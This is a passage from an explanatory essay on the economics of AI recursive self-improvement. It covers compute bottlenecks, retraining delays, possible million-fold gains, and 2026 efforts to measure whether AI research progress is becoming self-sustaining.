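Economists describe how well one input can replace another by the elasticity of substitution, σ. A more general formula, with equal weights on labour and computation, is

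R = (½L^ρ + ½C^ρ)^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

As σ approaches 1, this becomes Forethought's formula. If σ is 0.5 and L and C both start at 1, raising L to 900 increases R only from 1 to 1.998, and no amount of labour can raise it above 2. If σ is close to zero, extra labour doesn't increase R without extra chips. Software might then have eleven orders of magnitude of room to improve, but AI could not make those improvements quickly.

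In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu estimated σ with two models and got opposite answers. One implied that labour could readily replace computation. The other, which accounted for the growing size of frontier experiments, gave a σ of about zero. They had little data, especially on wages and computation used for research. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, which both of them later helped to write, calls their findings inconclusive.

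The disagreement is over how much researchers can learn from small experiments. If the next important idea, like the Transformer, shows its full advantage only at scale, AI researchers will need large experiments to recognise it. But they might waste less computation by avoiding bugs and choosing experiments better. Researchers interviewed for another forecast, *AI 2027*, thought that having a tenth of their computation would slow them by only 40%. That is a guess about a tenfold cut, whereas 900 times as much labour on the same chips would leave each unit of labour with 1/900 as much computation.

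Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill argue in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* that the available data are weak and the models poorly specified. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* suggests giving research teams randomly chosen amounts of labour and computation or, more cheaply, asking managers how much faster their teams would progress with twice as much of either. A commenter on Ho and Whitfill's post would rather study the barriers to automating real research, such as AI's poor data efficiency and inability to keep learning on the job.

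*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) models a different bottleneck, the research tasks that only people can do. In this model, better technology yields more AI labour per unit of computation and also reduces the share of tasks that need a person. While some tasks still need people, they can severely limit progress. If research consists of ten tasks that take equal time and people must do one of them, even infinitely fast AI cannot make the research more than ten times faster.

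### Retraining takes time

A better way of pre-training has no effect until someone trains a model with it. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) models this as a delay between an improvement and the greater research ability it brings. A longer delay slows the feedback, even if each improvement is large.

Cannell estimated in 2023 that the world had fewer than a million high-end GPUs, which together could do about 10²⁶ FLOPs a day. At 10¹⁵ operations a second, a million chips would do about 9 × 10²⁵. Based on his guess of GPT-4's training compute, this was enough for about ten GPT-4 training runs a day if every chip were used. A run of 10²⁸ FLOPs would have taken all the chips more than three months.

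That limit is now much weaker. According to an estimate cited in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, the world's AI computing capacity grows about 3.3-fold a year. If it grew at that rate from spring 2023 to October 2026, it has increased about 60-fold, to roughly 6 × 10²⁷ FLOPs a day:

| Chips used for a run of 10²⁸ FLOPs | 2023 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| All the world's AI chips, at full capacity | 100 days | under 2 days |
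| A tenth of them, at 40% of capacity | nearly 7 years | about 6 weeks |

Even a six-week training run is long in Forethought's model, because software that doubles every 11 days would double almost four times before the run finished. A developer could use some of the improvement to shorten training instead. With a tenfold gain in training efficiency, it could train a much better model in six weeks or match its existing model in four days. Forethought tested a version of its model that includes this trade-off, and its broad conclusions didn't change. Some improvements, such as faster code, fine-tuning and better ways of using a model while it runs, don't require full retraining.

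Cannell's arithmetic is therefore still a strong argument against an explosion within hours, which is how he defined "foom", but a much weaker one against an explosion that takes several months.

### How much a bounded gain could do

A gain can be bounded and still be very large. Forethought says that effective compute, which counts both physical computation and software efficiency, has recently grown about tenfold a year. Six years of progress would therefore amount to a million-fold increase. Ryan Greenblatt has estimated what this might mean in practice:

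| | First automated researchers | After a million-fold gain |
|---|---|---|
| Number of copies | 30,000 | 30 million |
| Thinking speed, compared with a person | 30 times | 120 times |
| Ability | Top human expert | Well beyond any human expert |

He guessed that the gap between these later systems and the best human expert would be about three times the gap between the best expert and a median one. This is a rough conversion, and nobody has tested it. A gap that large would require six orders of magnitude of software improvement, which is at the low end of Forethought's estimated limit of 6 to 16 but beyond Cannell's estimate of a "few".

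Even the scenario in the first column could transform research. Thirty thousand AI experts, each thinking 30 times as fast as a person, could do the intellectual work of 900,000 human experts without any further improvement in how they learn. If the world's chip capacity kept growing 3.3-fold a year and their owners kept the same share of it, there could be about 11 times as many copies two years later.

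*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* warns that rapid progress would leave less time to put safeguards in place if an AI's goals differed from what its makers intended. Rapid progress could also turn a small technical lead into a large gap in power between companies or countries. Even if self-improvement has a limit, a gain of a few orders of magnitude could be enough to create either danger if rivals and regulators were unable to respond in time.

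### Measuring acceleration in 2026

Tom Cunningham and colleagues tried to calculate in September 2026 whether AI progress was already feeding on itself. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, they ask whether progress would keep accelerating if human labour, chips and other outside inputs stopped growing. Their condition is

(return to research) × (gain in research effort from capability) × (gain in capability from efficiency) > 1

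Each term is an elasticity, the percentage change in one quantity caused by a 1% change in another. They put the return to research at about 1, because algorithmic efficiency and research resources had both roughly tripled each year. They measure capability on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines benchmarks using Ho and colleagues' method. Tripling efficiency adds about 7 points to a model's score. From these figures, they calculate that progress would sustain its own acceleration if each additional point increased research effort by more than about 15%.

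The actual increase appears to be smaller. When Claude 3.7 Sonnet came out in February 2025, studies had found no clear benefit to engineers from AI. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher, and in 2026 Anthropic's engineers reported that Claude made them about four times as productive. Spread evenly over 16 points, a fourfold increase is 9% per point, compounded. Cunningham and colleagues think the engineers probably overestimated the benefit.

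But the average may not reflect a recent change. If the whole fourfold gain had come from the last eight points, efficiency would have risen 19% per point, which is above the threshold. Cunningham and colleagues think the effect is growing and don't rule out self-sustaining acceleration in the near future. The threshold could also be higher, because the return to research would be below 1 if research resources are now growing much faster than threefold a year and efficiency growth hasn't sped up to match. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computation used for internal AI coding had grown 100-fold in six months.

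*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* also cites more direct signs that AI is taking on research work at Anthropic. Lines of code merged per engineer per day rose about eightfold between 2024 and the second quarter of 2026. When Anthropic compared its models' research decisions with those of human researchers, Claude Mythos Preview did better 64% of the time in April 2026, up from 50% for Claude models released in 2025. Neither figure measures the pace of progress, which may rise much less if experiments or the remaining human tasks slow the research.

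None of these measurements shows how far away the limit is. Forethought's model takes the starting return to research (r) and the distance to the limit as separate inputs, so two AI companies could have the same r today while one had a single order of magnitude of improvement left and the other had eleven. A fall in r would not show that the limit was near either, because a shortage of chips could cause it just as easily.

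Engineers know the maximum efficiency of some parts of the system. Cunningham and colleagues give the example of low-level code that runs at 50% efficiency, which can only become twice as fast. Nobody knows the maximum efficiency of a learning algorithm.
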